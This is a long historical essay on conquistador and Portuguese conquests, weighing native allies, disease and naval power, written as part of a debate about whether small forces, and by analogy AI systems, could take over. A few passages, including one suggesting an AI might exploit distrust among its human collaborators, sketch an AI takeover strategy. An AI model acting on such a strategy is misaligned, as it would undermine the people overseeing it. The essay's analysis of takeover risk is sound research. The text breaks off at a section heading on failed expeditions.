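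Cortés described the peace very differently. In his letter to the king, reproduced in Fitch (2004), Xicotencatl and about fifty leading men ask Cortés to admit them to the royal service and pardon their past errors. Contreras Martínez, in *La confrontación tlaxcalteca ante la Conquista*, doubts that a military society which had held off the Mexica for so long gave in out of awe. The Tlaxcalans also kept the alliance after the flight from Tenochtitlan, when the Spaniards can hardly have inspired awe.

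Motives are hard to establish because the only first-hand accounts are Spanish. In 1521 Cortés had the younger Xicotencatl hanged, supposedly for deserting before the siege. Cortés never mentioned it, and Díaz wrote about it decades later. Hassig finds the charge odd because many other allies left during the siege and nobody punished them. He thinks the explanation lies in Tlaxcalan politics.

Even if Tlaxcala made the key decisions, the Spaniards are an obvious part of the explanation for its victory. Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for nearly sixty years without winning, then won within two years of joining the Spaniards. Smallpox and a split among the Aztecs' own partners also helped. A force that makes up only 1% of an army can still decide the war if the rest couldn't have won without it.

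### Cholula and the captivity of Moctezuma

Restall went further in a 2018 book on the meeting of Cortés and Moctezuma. According to Cañizares-Esguerra's review of the book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Restall thinks the Tlaxcalans chose the route to Tenochtitlan and led the Spaniards out of their way to Cholula, where the visitors massacred the city's lords. Cortés told the king that he was preventing treachery, but in Restall's account the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre because Cholula had recently left an alliance with them and joined the Aztecs. This explains the detour better than Cortés's claim does. But the massacre also frightened other towns, which suited Cortés, so he may have helped plan it even if the Tlaxcalans had their own motive.

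Restall also denies that Cortés ever held Moctezuma prisoner, which goes further than the scholars who date the capture later than Cortés did. He argues that a few hundred battered men couldn't seriously have expected to rule an empire of millions from its capital. In his view, Moctezuma brought them to the city to add to his collections, which included a zoo, and kept them in a nearby palace as curiosities. Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book mentions a more practical motive, that Moctezuma hoped to use the Spaniards to shore up his own rule.

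If Restall is right, Cortés was only a guest during the months when Kokotajlo thinks he controlled Mexico, and his small force had taken over nothing before the coalition war of 1521. Even if Moctezuma was a prisoner, holding him protected the Spaniards only while people still obeyed him. When the city revolted in 1520, the Spaniards had Moctezuma appeal for calm, but the crowd ignored him, and the Mexica soon had a new ruler.

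### Texcoco's disputed throne

Texcoco was the second city of the Aztec Empire, and its ruling family was already divided when Cortés landed. Its king, Nezahualpilli, had died in 1515 without a settled heir, leaving many sons by different wives. Moctezuma backed Cacama, whose mother came from the Mexica royal family. Another son, Ixtlilxochitl, refused to accept this, raised an army and won control of the north of the kingdom.

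When Cortés returned to the valley at the end of 1520, Cacama was dead and a third brother, Coanacoch, held the throne of Texcoco. Coanacoch fled to Tenochtitlan. Ixtlilxochitl joined the Spaniards and brought thousands of Texcocans into the war, and Texcoco became the base from which Cortés launched his brigantines. The Mexica had lost half of their most important partner to a quarrel that began before the Spanish landed.

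Much of the detail comes from *The Native Conquistador*, an early seventeenth-century account by the prince's great-great-grandson, Alva Ixtlilxochitl. It makes the prince the protagonist of the conquest instead of Cortés. Alva Ixtlilxochitl had an obvious interest in telling it this way, and he was writing some eighty years after the events, but the quarrel itself isn't in much doubt. Hassig treats it as typical of central Mexican politics, in which many ruling families had such factions.

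### Malintzin

Cortés couldn't exploit any of these divisions until he could talk to local people. In the spring of 1519, Maya lords on the Gulf coast gave him twenty enslaved women. One of them, Malintzin, spoke Maya and Nahuatl. Jerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had learned Maya after a shipwreck, translated Cortés's Spanish into Maya, and she translated the Maya into Nahuatl. She later learned Spanish and could translate without Aguilar.

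According to World History Encyclopedia, this chain of interpreters let the invaders communicate with potential allies. They could find out which towns resented paying tribute and take part in negotiations that native states would otherwise have held without them. Cortés probably couldn't have stayed at the centre of a coalition he couldn't speak to. He found Malintzin largely by luck, and she had little choice about helping him. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reports that Restall regrets having once called her an "involuntary mistress" and now thinks "teenage sex slave" would have been more accurate.

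Pizarro relied less on luck. According to Lakeman, he brought back several local boys from an earlier voyage to Tumbes, on the coast of Peru, to train as interpreters. When he returned to Peru, they helped him learn that the Incas were fighting a civil war.

### How many allies fought at the siege

Estimates of the native army at Tenochtitlan differ more than tenfold. Matthew and Oudijk's volume gives at least 24,000, alongside some 500 Spaniards. Brokmann (2021), in *Impacto militar de la caída de Tenochtitlan*, gives 200,000 to 300,000 and about 1,500 Spaniards. In a second essay, Brokmann (2021) bases such totals on several Spanish chroniclers, who wrote that 100,000 to 150,000 Tlaxcalans mustered before the siege, and assumes that Texcoco and the other allies could match them.

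The sources often count captains instead of soldiers, which adds to the uncertainty. Cempoala, for example, sent forty captains. Each seems to have led either 200 or 400 men, so Cempoala could have sent 8,000 or 16,000 men.

One test of the totals is how much food they imply. The table uses HistoryNet's figures of two pounds of maize per person per day and 50 pounds per porter.

| Estimate | Native fighters | Porter loads of maize needed each day |
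|---|---|---|
| Matthew and Oudijk | 24,000 | 960 |
| Kokotajlo, low | 80,000 | 3,200 |
| Kokotajlo, high, and Brokmann, low | 200,000 | 8,000 |
| Brokmann, high | 300,000 | 12,000 |

Canoes could bring in much of this across the lake, so even the largest figure isn't impossible. But the besieging army would then have been one and a half times the size of Tenochtitlan's whole population. The higher totals are easier to believe if they include everyone who served at some point in the siege. Contingents certainly came and went. After the Mexica captured 68 Spaniards on a causeway on 30 June 1521, many of the allies went home, and the city fell only after large numbers had returned.

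Even the lowest estimate gives 48 native fighters for every Spaniard, so the case for the allies' importance doesn't depend on the higher figures.

### Peru: a succession war and its hostages

Inca custom made wars over the throne likely. A ruler was supposed to choose an heir from the sons of his principal wife, but Lakeman explains that every other son also had some claim. Ambitious sons gathered supporters and fought until one was left. When Huayna Capac died, Huascar held Cusco, while Atahualpa was in the north with most of the experienced army and its commanders. The two fought for about four years. Pizarro found much of Tumbes burned down because Atahualpa had punished it for siding with Huascar.

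By the time Pizarro captured Atahualpa, Atahualpa's generals had captured his brother Huascar. Atahualpa, himself a prisoner, ordered Huascar's death, probably because he feared Pizarro would put Huascar on the throne. The Spaniards held Atahualpa for eight months, and he was a much more useful hostage than Moctezuma. His armies held back, his subjects brought the ransom to Cajamarca, and Chalcuchima, one of his best generals, came there and became a prisoner too.

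By July 1533 the Spaniards had the ransom, reinforcements had arrived from Panama, and an army was rumoured to be coming to free Atahualpa. Pizarro had him strangled after a hurried trial. Huascar's supporters regarded Atahualpa as a usurper, so his death made it easier for the Spaniards to pose as their friends.

Pizarro then crowned Túpac Huallpa, a brother of Huascar, who died within a few months. Near Cusco another brother, Manco Inca, offered Pizarro an alliance. Atahualpa's generals had been hunting Manco, so he needed help, and the Spaniards needed a ruler whom people would obey. Over the next year Manco raised thousands of soldiers, and with Spanish cavalry they drove Atahualpa's remaining army out of the region. Manco may have seen this as winning the civil war with foreign help. He turned against the Spaniards only after they had imprisoned him and abused his family. Because many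 Inca princes had a claim to the throne, the Spaniards could replace him with yet another brother, Paullu, who stayed on their side until he died in 1549.

Other peoples didn't want an Inca ruler at all. The Incas had conquered most of their territory in only about sixty years, and many of their subjects remembered being independent. The Huanca, who lived around Jauja in the central highlands, gave the Spaniards food, porters and warriors from 1533. The Cañari of southern Ecuador helped the Spaniards take Quito in 1534. Atahualpa had massacred many of them for siding with Huascar. Both the Cañari and the Chachapoya, from the forested mountains of northern Peru, fought for the Spaniards when Manco besieged Cusco. The NOVA television documentary *The Great Inca Rebellion* calls native allies key to Manco's defeat.

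The view that allies did the conquering fits Peru less well than Mexico. Cortés had thousands of native warriors with him before he reached Tenochtitlan, whereas Pizarro seized Atahualpa in the ambush at Cajamarca with almost no native fighters. Pizarro made his most important alliances afterwards, so Andean allies can explain how the Spaniards kept what they had gained and took the rest of the country, but not how they captured its ruler.

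### Petitions and paintings

A conquistador who wanted a pension, an office or a grant of native labour had to send the Crown a report proving his merits. This gave Spaniards a reason to leave out anyone who might share the credit. In his first letter about the invasion of Guatemala, Pedro de Alvarado said nothing about native troops. In the second he mentioned, in parentheses, that he had 250 Spaniards and 5,000 or 6,000 "friendly Indians". Díaz complained that a chronicler had given Cortés the credit that belonged to his men, but he meant only the Spanish ones.

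Native lords and towns soon began sending petitions of their own. They wanted titles, privileges or relief from tribute, so they had as much reason to exaggerate as the Spaniards did. Xochimilco, a town on the lakes south of Tenochtitlan, claimed to have sent 12,000 men to the siege. In 1584 a lord from Tepexi, in what is now the state of Puebla, asked for exemption from tribute in return for his grandfather's service. About thirty witnesses supported his account that the grandfather had accepted a captain's title from Cortés and conquered as many as twenty towns before Tenochtitlan fell, apparently without Spanish troops. If the account is true, native forces carried out part of the "Spanish conquest" alone, but the witnesses were testifying more than sixty years after the events.

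The best evidence from Peru has the same weakness. Between 1558 and 1561, Huanca lords testified about their services in order to win rewards, and Espinoza Soriano published the testimony in the early 1970s. Their record-keepers read out lists from knotted cords, covering the people, animals, food and cloth that the Spaniards had received since 1533. Itemised lists are harder to invent than general claims of loyalty, so they are good evidence that the Huanca supplied a great deal, but they don't show how much Huanca warriors mattered in battle. Historians have even less evidence for most other Andean peoples. Dyck notes that few people recorded the last days of Inca rule at the time, and that most of the printed accounts came from Spaniards who hadn't taken part.

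Native painters also had the king in mind as an audience. The Lienzo de Tlaxcala, a large painted cloth from about 1552, and the related *Historia de Tlaxcala* present the Tlaxcalans as loyal to Spain from the beginning. *Native conquistadors* (Carballo 2021) describes a scene in the *Historia* in which local people welcome Cortés with turkeys and other food at a place where, according to other sources, they fought him. The Huamantla Map, made by the Otomi people on Tlaxcala's northern frontier, shows gifts too, but also bearded horsemen cutting off people's heads. Tlaxcala's rulers left out the fighting to help their case for special treatment.

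Admissions against the writer's own interest are more trustworthy than either side's boasts. Alvarado gained nothing by mentioning 5,000 native troops, so he probably had at least that many. The Tlaxcalans' paintings can't establish who was in charge. Showing the Spanish as leaders would count as an admission if the Tlaxcalans expected a greater reward for leading the war themselves, but they were petitioning a Spanish king, who was more likely to reward loyal servants than independent conquerors.

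### The Puruchuco skeletons

Such motives don't affect skeletal evidence. At Puruchuco, between Lima and the mountains, archaeologists excavated two cemeteries with pottery from about 1470 to 1540. Murphy, Gaither and colleagues (2010), in *Violence and weapon‐related trauma at Puruchuco‐Huaquerones, Peru*, examined the remains of 258 people aged over 15 and found that 48 had injuries from around the time of death, which show no sign of healing.

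In one cemetery, where mourners had hastily buried many of the bodies in shallow graves, 30 of 120 skeletons had such injuries. According to Science News' *Inca cemetery holds brutal glimpses of Spanish violence*, five of the 30 had wounds that probably came from European weapons. One man had apparently been shot in the head. Another had three small rectangular holes in the back of his skull, like those left by steel spikes in skulls from an English battlefield of 1461. An earlier count in NOVA's *The Producer's Story* found three clear victims of Spanish weapons among 70 people.

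There is fairly good evidence that the wound came from a gunshot. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The first gunshot victim in Americas* (2007) reported that a plug of bone from the wound contained five or six times as much iron as bone elsewhere in the skull, which suggests that a musket ball caused it rather than a sling stone.

Most of the other head injuries probably came from clubs or maces. Pringle (2010), in *Francisco Pizarro’s Forgotten Army?*, took this as a sign that native people had played a large part in the conquest. Murphy and colleagues think the dead may have died in the failed Inca attack on Lima in 1536, and that Andean allies of the Spaniards may have killed many of them.

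But Andeans were also killing one another before the Spaniards came. In the second cemetery, 18 of 138 people had injuries from around the time of death, all caused by Inca weapons. At the same rate, about 16 of the 120 people in the first cemetery would have had such injuries even without an attack on Lima. The actual number was 30, which leaves about 14 extra cases. European weapons caused at least five injuries, which is a sixth of all the cases but would be more than a third of the extra ones. The comparison is rough because some people in the second cemetery may also have died in the conquest.

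Wounds to soft tissue also leave no mark on bone. This may be why none of the skeletons had sword cuts, although Spanish accounts often mention swords. A thrust to the belly, for example, would usually miss the bone. Spaniards might also have used native clubs. And even a perfect count of who killed whom wouldn't show who decided the battle. If horsemen broke up an Inca force and native allies clubbed the fugitives to death, nearly all the wounds would come from clubs, but the allies might not have won without the horses.

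### Why the allies ended as subjects

If native states were using the Spaniards, it is strange that they all ended up under Spanish rule. Carballo thinks they had misunderstood what kind of empire they were dealing with. Mexican states usually ruled indirectly, as the Aztecs did, so the Tlaxcalans could reasonably expect a victory to remove the Aztecs and leave Tlaxcala much as it was, perhaps with subjects of its own. Kim MacQuarrie, a popular historian, similarly tells Wiener in the interview *The Last Days of the Incas (Kim MacQuarrie)* that the allies in both conquests didn't realise the newcomers would be more dangerous to them than the Aztecs or Incas had been.

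For some years little happened to correct this mistake. Spanish expeditions followed native guides along native routes, and local lords raised and led their own troops. *Review of Indian Conquistadors* (Gallup-Diaz, 2010) quotes one contributor's finding that native paintings depict the alliance with the Spaniards no differently from earlier conquests. People in some Nahua towns even found life better for a while after the Aztecs fell. Spanish control tightened gradually, so there was no obvious moment to rebel.

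Meanwhile, the balance of numbers was moving in the Spaniards' favour. HistoryNet's article estimates that new landings multiplied the number of Spaniards in the war perhaps eightfold, although only about half survived. More kept coming after 1521, while epidemics and the wars shrank native armies. On one expedition to San Salvador, 300 native soldiers set out and 140 came back. If new Spaniards had not kept arriving, Tlaxcala and Texcoco could probably have got rid of the others once the Aztecs were gone.

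Still, native people vastly outnumbered Spaniards for decades, and by the 1530s everyone must have known what the Spaniards wanted. Rivalries among native peoples explain more at this stage. People thought of themselves as Tlaxcalans or Huanca, not as Indians with a common cause, and could fear a neighbour's success as much as a Spaniard's. Restall calls this micropatriotism and lists it with disease and metal weapons as one of the three main causes of the conquest.

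The Spaniards benefited from being the hub of the alliance. Tlaxcala, Texcoco and the other partners each had an agreement with Cortés but often distrusted one another. If ten towns had 5,000 warriors each and there were 1,000 Spaniards, the towns together would outnumber the Spaniards 50 to 1. But if one town rebelled and the others stayed loyal, it would face 46,000 opponents. Even five towns acting together would have 25,000 warriors against 26,000. Six would have to rise at the same time to have the larger army, and each would have to trust five rivals not to betray the plan for a reward.

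A native state such as Tlaxcala would have struggled to lead the alliance, because it had old enemies and its neighbours would have feared a new Tenochtitlan. The Spaniards were outsiders with no local feuds, they had weapons that everyone wanted on their side, and they could offer the favour of a distant king. A small military edge could therefore help them a great deal, but only because the people around them were already divided. An AI might gain a similar position if its human collaborators distrusted one another.

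Manco's rebellion was the best test of whether native people could break away from this arrangement. He knew the Spaniards well by 1536, and he raised a far larger army than theirs. But Paullu wanted the throne, and the Huanca, Cañari and Chachapoya had good reasons to fear an Inca revival, so they sided with the Spaniards. Similarly, when peoples in western Mexico rebelled in the Mixtón War of 1540–42, the viceroy marched against them with thousands of Nahua warriors, many of them under their own lords.

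## How much the Portuguese conquered in the Indian Ocean

The peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with smallpox and measles as long as Europeans had, and they already knew guns, steel and horses, so neither epidemics nor unfamiliar weapons can explain Albuquerque's victories. Kokotajlo made this point when he argued with Barnett about disease. Barnett answered that Albuquerque had mostly taken trading ports, not civilisations. Kokotajlo replied that Malacca, at least, was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than the force that captured it.

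Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, argue that 168 men could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire the way Pizarro's men brought down the Incas. But they also write that "even a slight military advantage" was decisive against societies cut off from outside technology. If they are right, isolation explains much of the Spanish success in the Americas, and the Indian Ocean shows what a slight advantage achieves against societies that were not isolated.

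### Ships and guns at sea

King Manuel sent Pedro Álvares Cabral to India in 1500 with orders to keep his distance from hostile ships and force them to surrender with artillery alone. Two years later Vicente Sodré used these tactics off the Malabar Coast of south-west India against about 20 large ships and 70 small ones. He had five caravels, three larger carracks and ten small merchantmen. He put the caravels in a line, with the carracks behind them, sailed through the enemy fleet firing, then turned round and did it again.

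According to the account Subrahmanyam and Parker quote, each caravel had four heavy guns below deck and each carrack had twelve, for a total of 56. The gunners measured their powder into bags beforehand so they could reload quickly. They aimed the heavy guns at the waterline and the lighter ones at the masts and crews. The Indian ships also had many guns, but these were small and did no structural damage.

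Few states in the region could build a fleet like Portugal's. *Moving Beyond the Military Revolution* (Carvalhal, Murteira and de Jesus) describes the Portuguese navy as unusual even in Europe, because it was a permanent force of large, cannon-armed sailing ships that could cross oceans. Some Asian ships had no iron nails in their hulls, which made them vulnerable to gunfire, according to de Jesus's *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (2021). He adds that hardly any Asian state except China had a war fleet, so the Portuguese often fought merchants.

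The military historian Devereaux slightly overstates Portuguese naval strength when he calls their warships "functionally unbeatable" by anything else afloat in the region. In March 1508 a fleet from Mamluk Egypt, with help from Diu in Gujarat and from Malabar Muslims, defeated the Portuguese at Chaul. The Portuguese had run short of gunpowder, and one account says that a heavy gun from Diu sank the ship of their commander, Lourenço de Almeida.

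His father, the viceroy Francisco de Almeida, destroyed the Mamluk fleet off Diu in February 1509. One of his ships, the *Frol de la Mar*, fired 600 cannonballs that day, according to a passage from Roger Crowley's *Conquerors* in Far Outliers' *Loss of Portugal's Flagship, 1512*. De Jesus treats the battle as a clear example of superior gunnery, but Subrahmanyam and Parker think the Mamluks lost mainly because their allies from Diu abandoned them. Both may be partly right, but the second explanation makes Diu weaker evidence of a technological gap. The defeat mattered either way because Egypt had little timber and couldn't quickly build another fleet on the Red Sea.

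### Albuquerque's attacks, 1507–1515

The table lists Albuquerque's main attacks and the battle of Diu. The figures are approximate, and the numbers for the opposing side come mostly from Portuguese chroniclers.

| Attack | Portuguese side | Opposing side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormuz, 1507 | 6 ships, 460 men | perhaps 15,000 or more armed men | tribute and a half-built fort, abandoned in early 1508 |
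| Diu, 1509 | about 18 ships, well over 1,000 men | about a dozen large ships and many small craft | Mamluk fleet destroyed |
| Calicut, January 1510 | about 2,000 men | unknown | driven off |
| Goa, early 1510 | about 1,200 Portuguese, plus local allies | a small garrison, then an army of over 40,000 | taken, then lost in May |
| Goa, November 1510 | about 1,500–1,700 Portuguese, plus local allies | a garrison of about 8,000 | retaken |
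| Malacca, 1511 | 1,500 Portuguese, 800 Chinese and Indian allies | perhaps 20,000 | taken |
| Aden, 1513 | 1,000–1,700 Portuguese, plus Indian troops | a walled city | driven off |
| Hormuz, 1515 | 27 ships, about 1,500 Portuguese and 700 Indians | little resistance | secured |

The chroniclers' numbers can be very wrong. Some chroniclers wrote that about 100 Portuguese had defended Cochin, south of Calicut, against 80,000 men in 1504. De Jesus thinks there were at most 5,000 attackers against about 130 Portuguese and Cochin's own small army. On that estimate, the Portuguese were outnumbered by at most about 38 to 1 rather than 800 to 1, and by less if we count their allies. Cochin also stands in a lagoon, so the attackers had to come through narrow openings where the defenders could concentrate their fire.

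At Malacca, Albuquerque tried to bombard the city into surrender. When this failed, his men landed and stormed the stockades. Contemporaries put the population at over 100,000, but Malacca had no regular fortifications and, by their account, few gunners and little powder. Albuquerque built a timber fort within a month, and then one of stone taken from mosques and houses. Sultan Mahmud escaped and spent years attacking his old capital from new bases. Kokotajlo correctly says that the city was a state in its own right, but the Portuguese never subdued the rest of the sultanate.

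The stone fort had old-fashioned vertical walls. Angled bastions, which European engineers were designing as a defense against cannon, reached Portuguese Asia only in the 1540s, at Diu. Subrahmanyam and Parker say the older style was perfectly adequate against most local rulers, so the early forts did not depend on the latest military engineering.

### Help from Cochin, Timoji and the merchants

The Portuguese couldn't have made these attacks without a friendly port where they could repair ships, store food and load pepper. The ruler of Cochin gave them one because he wanted protection from his overlord, the Zamorin of Calicut. They needed the alliance at least as much as he did, because Lisbon was six months or more away by sea.

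Albuquerque was preparing to sail for the Red Sea in 1510 when Timoji, a Hindu sea captain from the coast south of Goa, persuaded him to attack Goa instead. Timoji told him that the ruler of Bijapur had just died and that Goa was poorly defended. He also supplied ships and men, and Albuquerque later put him in charge of collecting taxes on the surrounding land. By November, when the Portuguese attacked again, most of the Bijapuri army had left to fight enemies inland. Local quarrels helped the Portuguese here, as they later helped Cortés, but the Portuguese took one city rather than an empire.

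Goa's defenders also had European help. An Italian who took part in the November attack reported that the victors killed about 2,000 people, nearly all of them Turks or renegade Christians, including many Venetians and Genoese. He was probably exaggerating, but European renegades moved easily between employers and took their knowledge of guns with them.

Portuguese protection suited some influential people in both Malacca and Hormuz. Foreign merchants made up much of Malacca's population, and many had grievances against the sultan. Chinese merchants lent the Portuguese boats for the landing. Nina Chatu, a Tamil merchant, had already helped Portuguese prisoners there, and Albuquerque put him in charge of the city's Hindu community after the conquest. At Hormuz in 1515, a powerful minister dominated the young king. Albuquerque had the minister killed at a meeting, and the king agreed to Portuguese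 control.

### Calicut, Aden and Tunmen

The attack on Calicut in January 1510 went badly once the Portuguese left the shore. Marshal Fernando Coutinho, who had come from Lisbon with orders to destroy the city, led his men through narrow streets to loot the Zamorin's palace. The defenders cut them off on the way back. Coutinho and perhaps 300 others died. Albuquerque was badly wounded, and his men carried him to the ships. Three years later a new Zamorin made peace and let the Portuguese build a fort.

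Albuquerque attacked Aden in March 1513. His men tried to scale the walls, but too many crowded onto the ladders at once and broke them. The few who got inside were soon trapped. De Jesus blames poor control of the operation, and sees the defeat as evidence that the Portuguese had less of an advantage when they couldn't use naval power. Because Albuquerque never took Aden, ships could still carry pepper into the Red Sea.

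The Portuguese did worst against China. In 1521 a Ming fleet drove them out of Tunmen, an anchorage near present-day Hong Kong, and in 1522 another defeated a new squadron under Martim Afonso de Melo. The Chinese had strong ships, and in the second battle they used Portuguese guns they had captured and copied. China was nearly a military match for the Portuguese, had a navy and had enough warning to prepare, and it won at sea, where the Portuguese were strongest. From the 1550s the Portuguese lived at Macau as tenants, with Chinese permission.

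### Why larger states left the ports in Portuguese hands

J. C. Sharman, a political scientist at Cambridge, uses this record to dispute the idea that Europeans conquered the world through better warfare. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), he argues that Europeans had no general military superiority in these centuries and expanded partly by deferring to strong Asian and African states. In *Myths of military revolution*, he adds that the changes said to have transformed warfare in Europe were missing from European expeditions overseas. According to a review on StrategyPage, he treats the Americas as a special case, where disease mattered more than military skill.

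The historian M. N. Pearson, as de Jesus summarises him, explains why a strong state might leave a foreign fort on its coast. The sultans and nobles of Gujarat measured power in land and armies and took little interest in the sea. Bijapur's priorities seem to have been similar. Ten years after it lost Goa, it brought at least 400 heavy guns to Raichur, an inland fortress town, and lost a battle there to Vijayanagara's cavalry. A port was worth much less to such a ruler than to the Portuguese, who depended on the sea.

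De Jesus thinks the rulers' indifference is too simple an explanation, because recent studies show that merchants were welcome at Asian courts. Some rulers also tried hard to retake the ports. Gujarat besieged Diu for months in 1546, and Bijapur and its allies attacked Goa and Chaul in 1570–71. These attacks failed, partly because an army on land can't starve a fort that receives food and soldiers by sea. Most rulers seem to have thought the ports weren't worth the effort of retaking them. Targets like that are useful to a conqueror with a small advantage, but a ruler will usually think a capital is worth retaking.

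Sharman also asks why nobody else tried what the Portuguese did. In *Gunboat Diplomacy*, he attributes this partly to custom: non-Western powers with equivalent technology almost never used large fleets to force their way into trade. The summary of a related article, *Power and Profit at Sea*, adds that Europeans had a technical capacity that Eastern empires lacked. When a critic made a similar point about motives, Kokotajlo found it hard to believe that the Ottomans or an Indian state wouldn't have taken over the ocean first if they could have.

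China's behaviour supports Sharman's view on this point. It had sent huge fleets across the Indian Ocean in the early 1400s without setting up a system of tolls, and after 1522 it didn't pursue the Portuguese to Malacca. The Ottomans' behaviour fits Kokotajlo's view better. According to OER Project's *The Cosmopolitan Indian Ocean*, the Portuguese capture of Hormuz helped prompt the Ottomans to launch a naval campaign. Stronger neighbours who are indifferent to a conqueror at first may therefore respond once it succeeds.

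### How the cartaz worked

The Portuguese didn't need to carry most of the ocean's trade to profit from it. From 1502 they sold passes to other people's ships, and the system worked roughly like this:

1. A merchant applied to a Portuguese fort or official for a cartaz and paid a small fee.
2. The pass named the ship, its captain and its destination, and described its weapons and permitted cargo. It usually banned spices, which the crown wanted for itself, and enemies such as Turks.
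3. The merchant had to call at a Portuguese port, such as Goa or Hormuz, and pay customs duty there.
4. Portuguese patrols stopped ships at sea. If a ship had no pass or had broken its terms, they could seize it and its cargo, and they often enslaved or killed the crew.

Customs duty brought in much more than the fee for the pass. Carvalhal, Murteira and de Jesus say that the Estado da Índia got most of its revenue from indirect taxes, such as customs and sales monopolies. They also point out that armed force had not been a usual part of trade in these waters. Merchants who bought the pass were therefore paying mainly for protection from the Portuguese.

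A few patrol ships could tax many merchants because anyone who evaded the duty risked losing their ship and cargo. Suppose the ship and cargo were worth 10,000 gold coins and the duty was 5%, or 500 coins. Sailing without a pass would lose money on average if patrols caught more than one evader in twenty.

Enforcing a ban on a cargo is much harder than taxing it. Suppose a smuggler buys pepper for 10,000 coins and can sell it in the Red Sea for 20,000. If we ignore the value of the ship, smuggling is profitable on average until patrols catch half of the smugglers. So a fleet that could easily enforce a small tax might be far too weak to enforce a monopoly, which fits what happened fairly well.

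### How much trade the Portuguese controlled

The Portuguese badly disrupted the old pepper route through the Red Sea and Egypt at first, and Venetian merchants found much less to buy in Alexandria. In good years Portuguese ships carried very roughly 1,000 to 1,500 tonnes of pepper round Africa to Lisbon. But the Red Sea route recovered. Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice, argued in 1940 that by about 1560 it was bringing at least as much pepper to the Mediterranean as it had before the Portuguese reached India. On his figures, the Portuguese probably supplied about half of Europe's pepper by then, or somewhat less.

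Europe was also a minor customer. By rough modern estimates, it bought perhaps a quarter of Asia's pepper, and Asians used the rest. If the Portuguese carried half of Europe's share, they handled about an eighth of the total.

Other traders evaded the patrols. Subrahmanyam and Parker say the Mappilas, Muslim merchants of the Malabar Coast, put guns on their ships and kept trading with Gujarat, the Maldives and the Red Sea. From the 1530s Aceh, a sultanate in northern Sumatra, revived its own pepper trade with Ottoman help.

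No reliable totals exist for Asian shipping. The cartaz was most effective off western India and around Hormuz, where the Portuguese had forts and regular patrols. In the Bay of Bengal and the South China Sea, they were one group of traders among many. Probably no more than about 10,000 Portuguese lived in all of Asia at any time, so they could hardly have run most of its trade.

### Three claims from the AI debate

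In his 2020 talk, Kokotajlo showed a map of Portuguese territory in India that he said had astonished him. He admitted that he hadn't checked the dates and that the conquests had taken longer than Albuquerque's campaigns. Such maps often combine Portuguese holdings from different centuries. When Albuquerque died in 1515, the Portuguese held the island of Goa and a few forts on the coast. Bijapur gave them two neighbouring districts in 1543, and they also acquired a strip of coast further north. Even in the twentieth century, after further additions, Portuguese India covered only about 4,000 square kilometres, or roughly 0.1% of the subcontinent.

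Kokotajlo also said that the Portuguese had defeated the Ottoman Empire in several naval battles during Albuquerque's six or so years, which is wrong. Turks served in the fleet at Chaul and Diu, but it belonged to Mamluk Egypt, which the Ottomans did not conquer until 1517. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the Ottomans stopped the Portuguese at Jeddah that year and launched counterattacks in the Red Sea in the 1530s and the Persian Gulf in the 1550s. They failed to break Portugal's hold on the western Indian Ocean, so Kokotajlo's claim has some truth for later decades.

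The third claim came from a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, who suggested that the Portuguese owed much of their success to the lateen, a triangular sail that lets a ship zigzag against the wind. He argued that local ships had to wait for the monsoon to change direction every six months, while the Portuguese could sail wherever they wanted. Kokotajlo then read that local sailors had copied the lateen within 20 years of the Portuguese arrival, and wondered why nobody had brought it from the Mediterranean earlier.

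Historians long believed that Arab and Indian ships had used lateen (triangular) or similar sails for centuries before 1498. Some now doubt it, because clear evidence from before the Portuguese arrival is scarce. The Portuguese may therefore have had sails that local ships lacked, but the monsoon still limited when and where they could sail. After Albuquerque lost Goa in May 1510, the weather trapped his fleet in the river there until August, short of food and under fire. The next year he set out for the Red Sea, met contrary winds and went to Malacca instead.

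### Fighting away from the ships

The Portuguese could also win on land, but they had to work much harder. In 1512 a Bijapuri force held the fort of Benasterim on Goa's island. Albuquerque's naval guns did little damage to the fort, and the defenders had cannon too. He won by sending out trained blocks of men with pikes and arquebuses, a method he learned from veterans of wars in Italy.

The Portuguese advantage in artillery didn't last. In 1513 Albuquerque told the king that gunsmiths in Goa made better iron guns than Germany did, and complained that his enemies in western India had adopted Portuguese artillery, arms and fortresses. Only 13 years earlier, Cabral had bombarded Calicut and met no serious return fire. By 1546 an official could identify more than 130 smuggled Portuguese cannon in the small kingdoms around Cochin. De Jesus concludes that the Portuguese may have been superior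 in the first decades, but that the evidence doesn't support their superiority in the middle of the century.

In 1547 the governor João de Castro landed near Broach in Gujarat with about 1,800 men and met the sultan, who had about 5,000. Castro's men began to chase the Gujaratis inland, but he suspected a trap and ordered them back to the boats. He was only willing to fight beside the river, where the sultan refused to fight.

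Castro was outnumbered less than three to one, far less than Cortés or Pizarro had been, but he still judged an inland battle too dangerous. Against near-peers, a modest advantage at sea let a few thousand Portuguese take valuable ports and tax some of the ships that passed. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that a small force can win a lot without being stronger than everyone else. But this advantage didn't give the Portuguese control of the large societies behind the ports, which is what an AI takeover would most resemble.

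## Failed expeditions and the choice of cases

João de Castro turned back at Broach, but many other Spanish and Portuguese commanders marched inland, and several lost nearly everyone they took. Kokotajlo's three examples are all successes. A critic could say he chose them for that reason, and that a fuller list would make small forces look much less dangerous.

Kokotajlo rejects this charge and denies that the conquistadors failed often. He cites the size of the two American empires, the dozens of less successful but still impressive conquerors from the same region and period, and the fact that the Portuguese had only one Indian Ocean to attack. When he started writing, he knew about Cortés and Pizarro but had never heard of Albuquerque. He guessed that there would be similar stories from about the same time and found one that morning.

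His guess was a real prediction, and it came true. But a search for successful conquerors won't find the failed ones. A search for Spanish commanders in the Americas in the 1520s would have found at least three disasters. The clustering of the successes in time and place suggests a common cause, though it doesn't show whether that cause was ships, steel, experience or germs. It also means the cases aren't independent. Pizarro copied Cortés, so the fall of Peru is partly the same evidence as the fall of Mexico.

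Failures are also easier to forget. Vergara and Quiroz (2024) open a review of recent books by naming the few conquistadors everyone knows, including Cortés and Pizarro. The books cover Pedro de Alvarado's failed bid for a share of Peru, a German banking family's colony in Venezuela, and Mapuche resistance in Chile.

### The expeditions that failed

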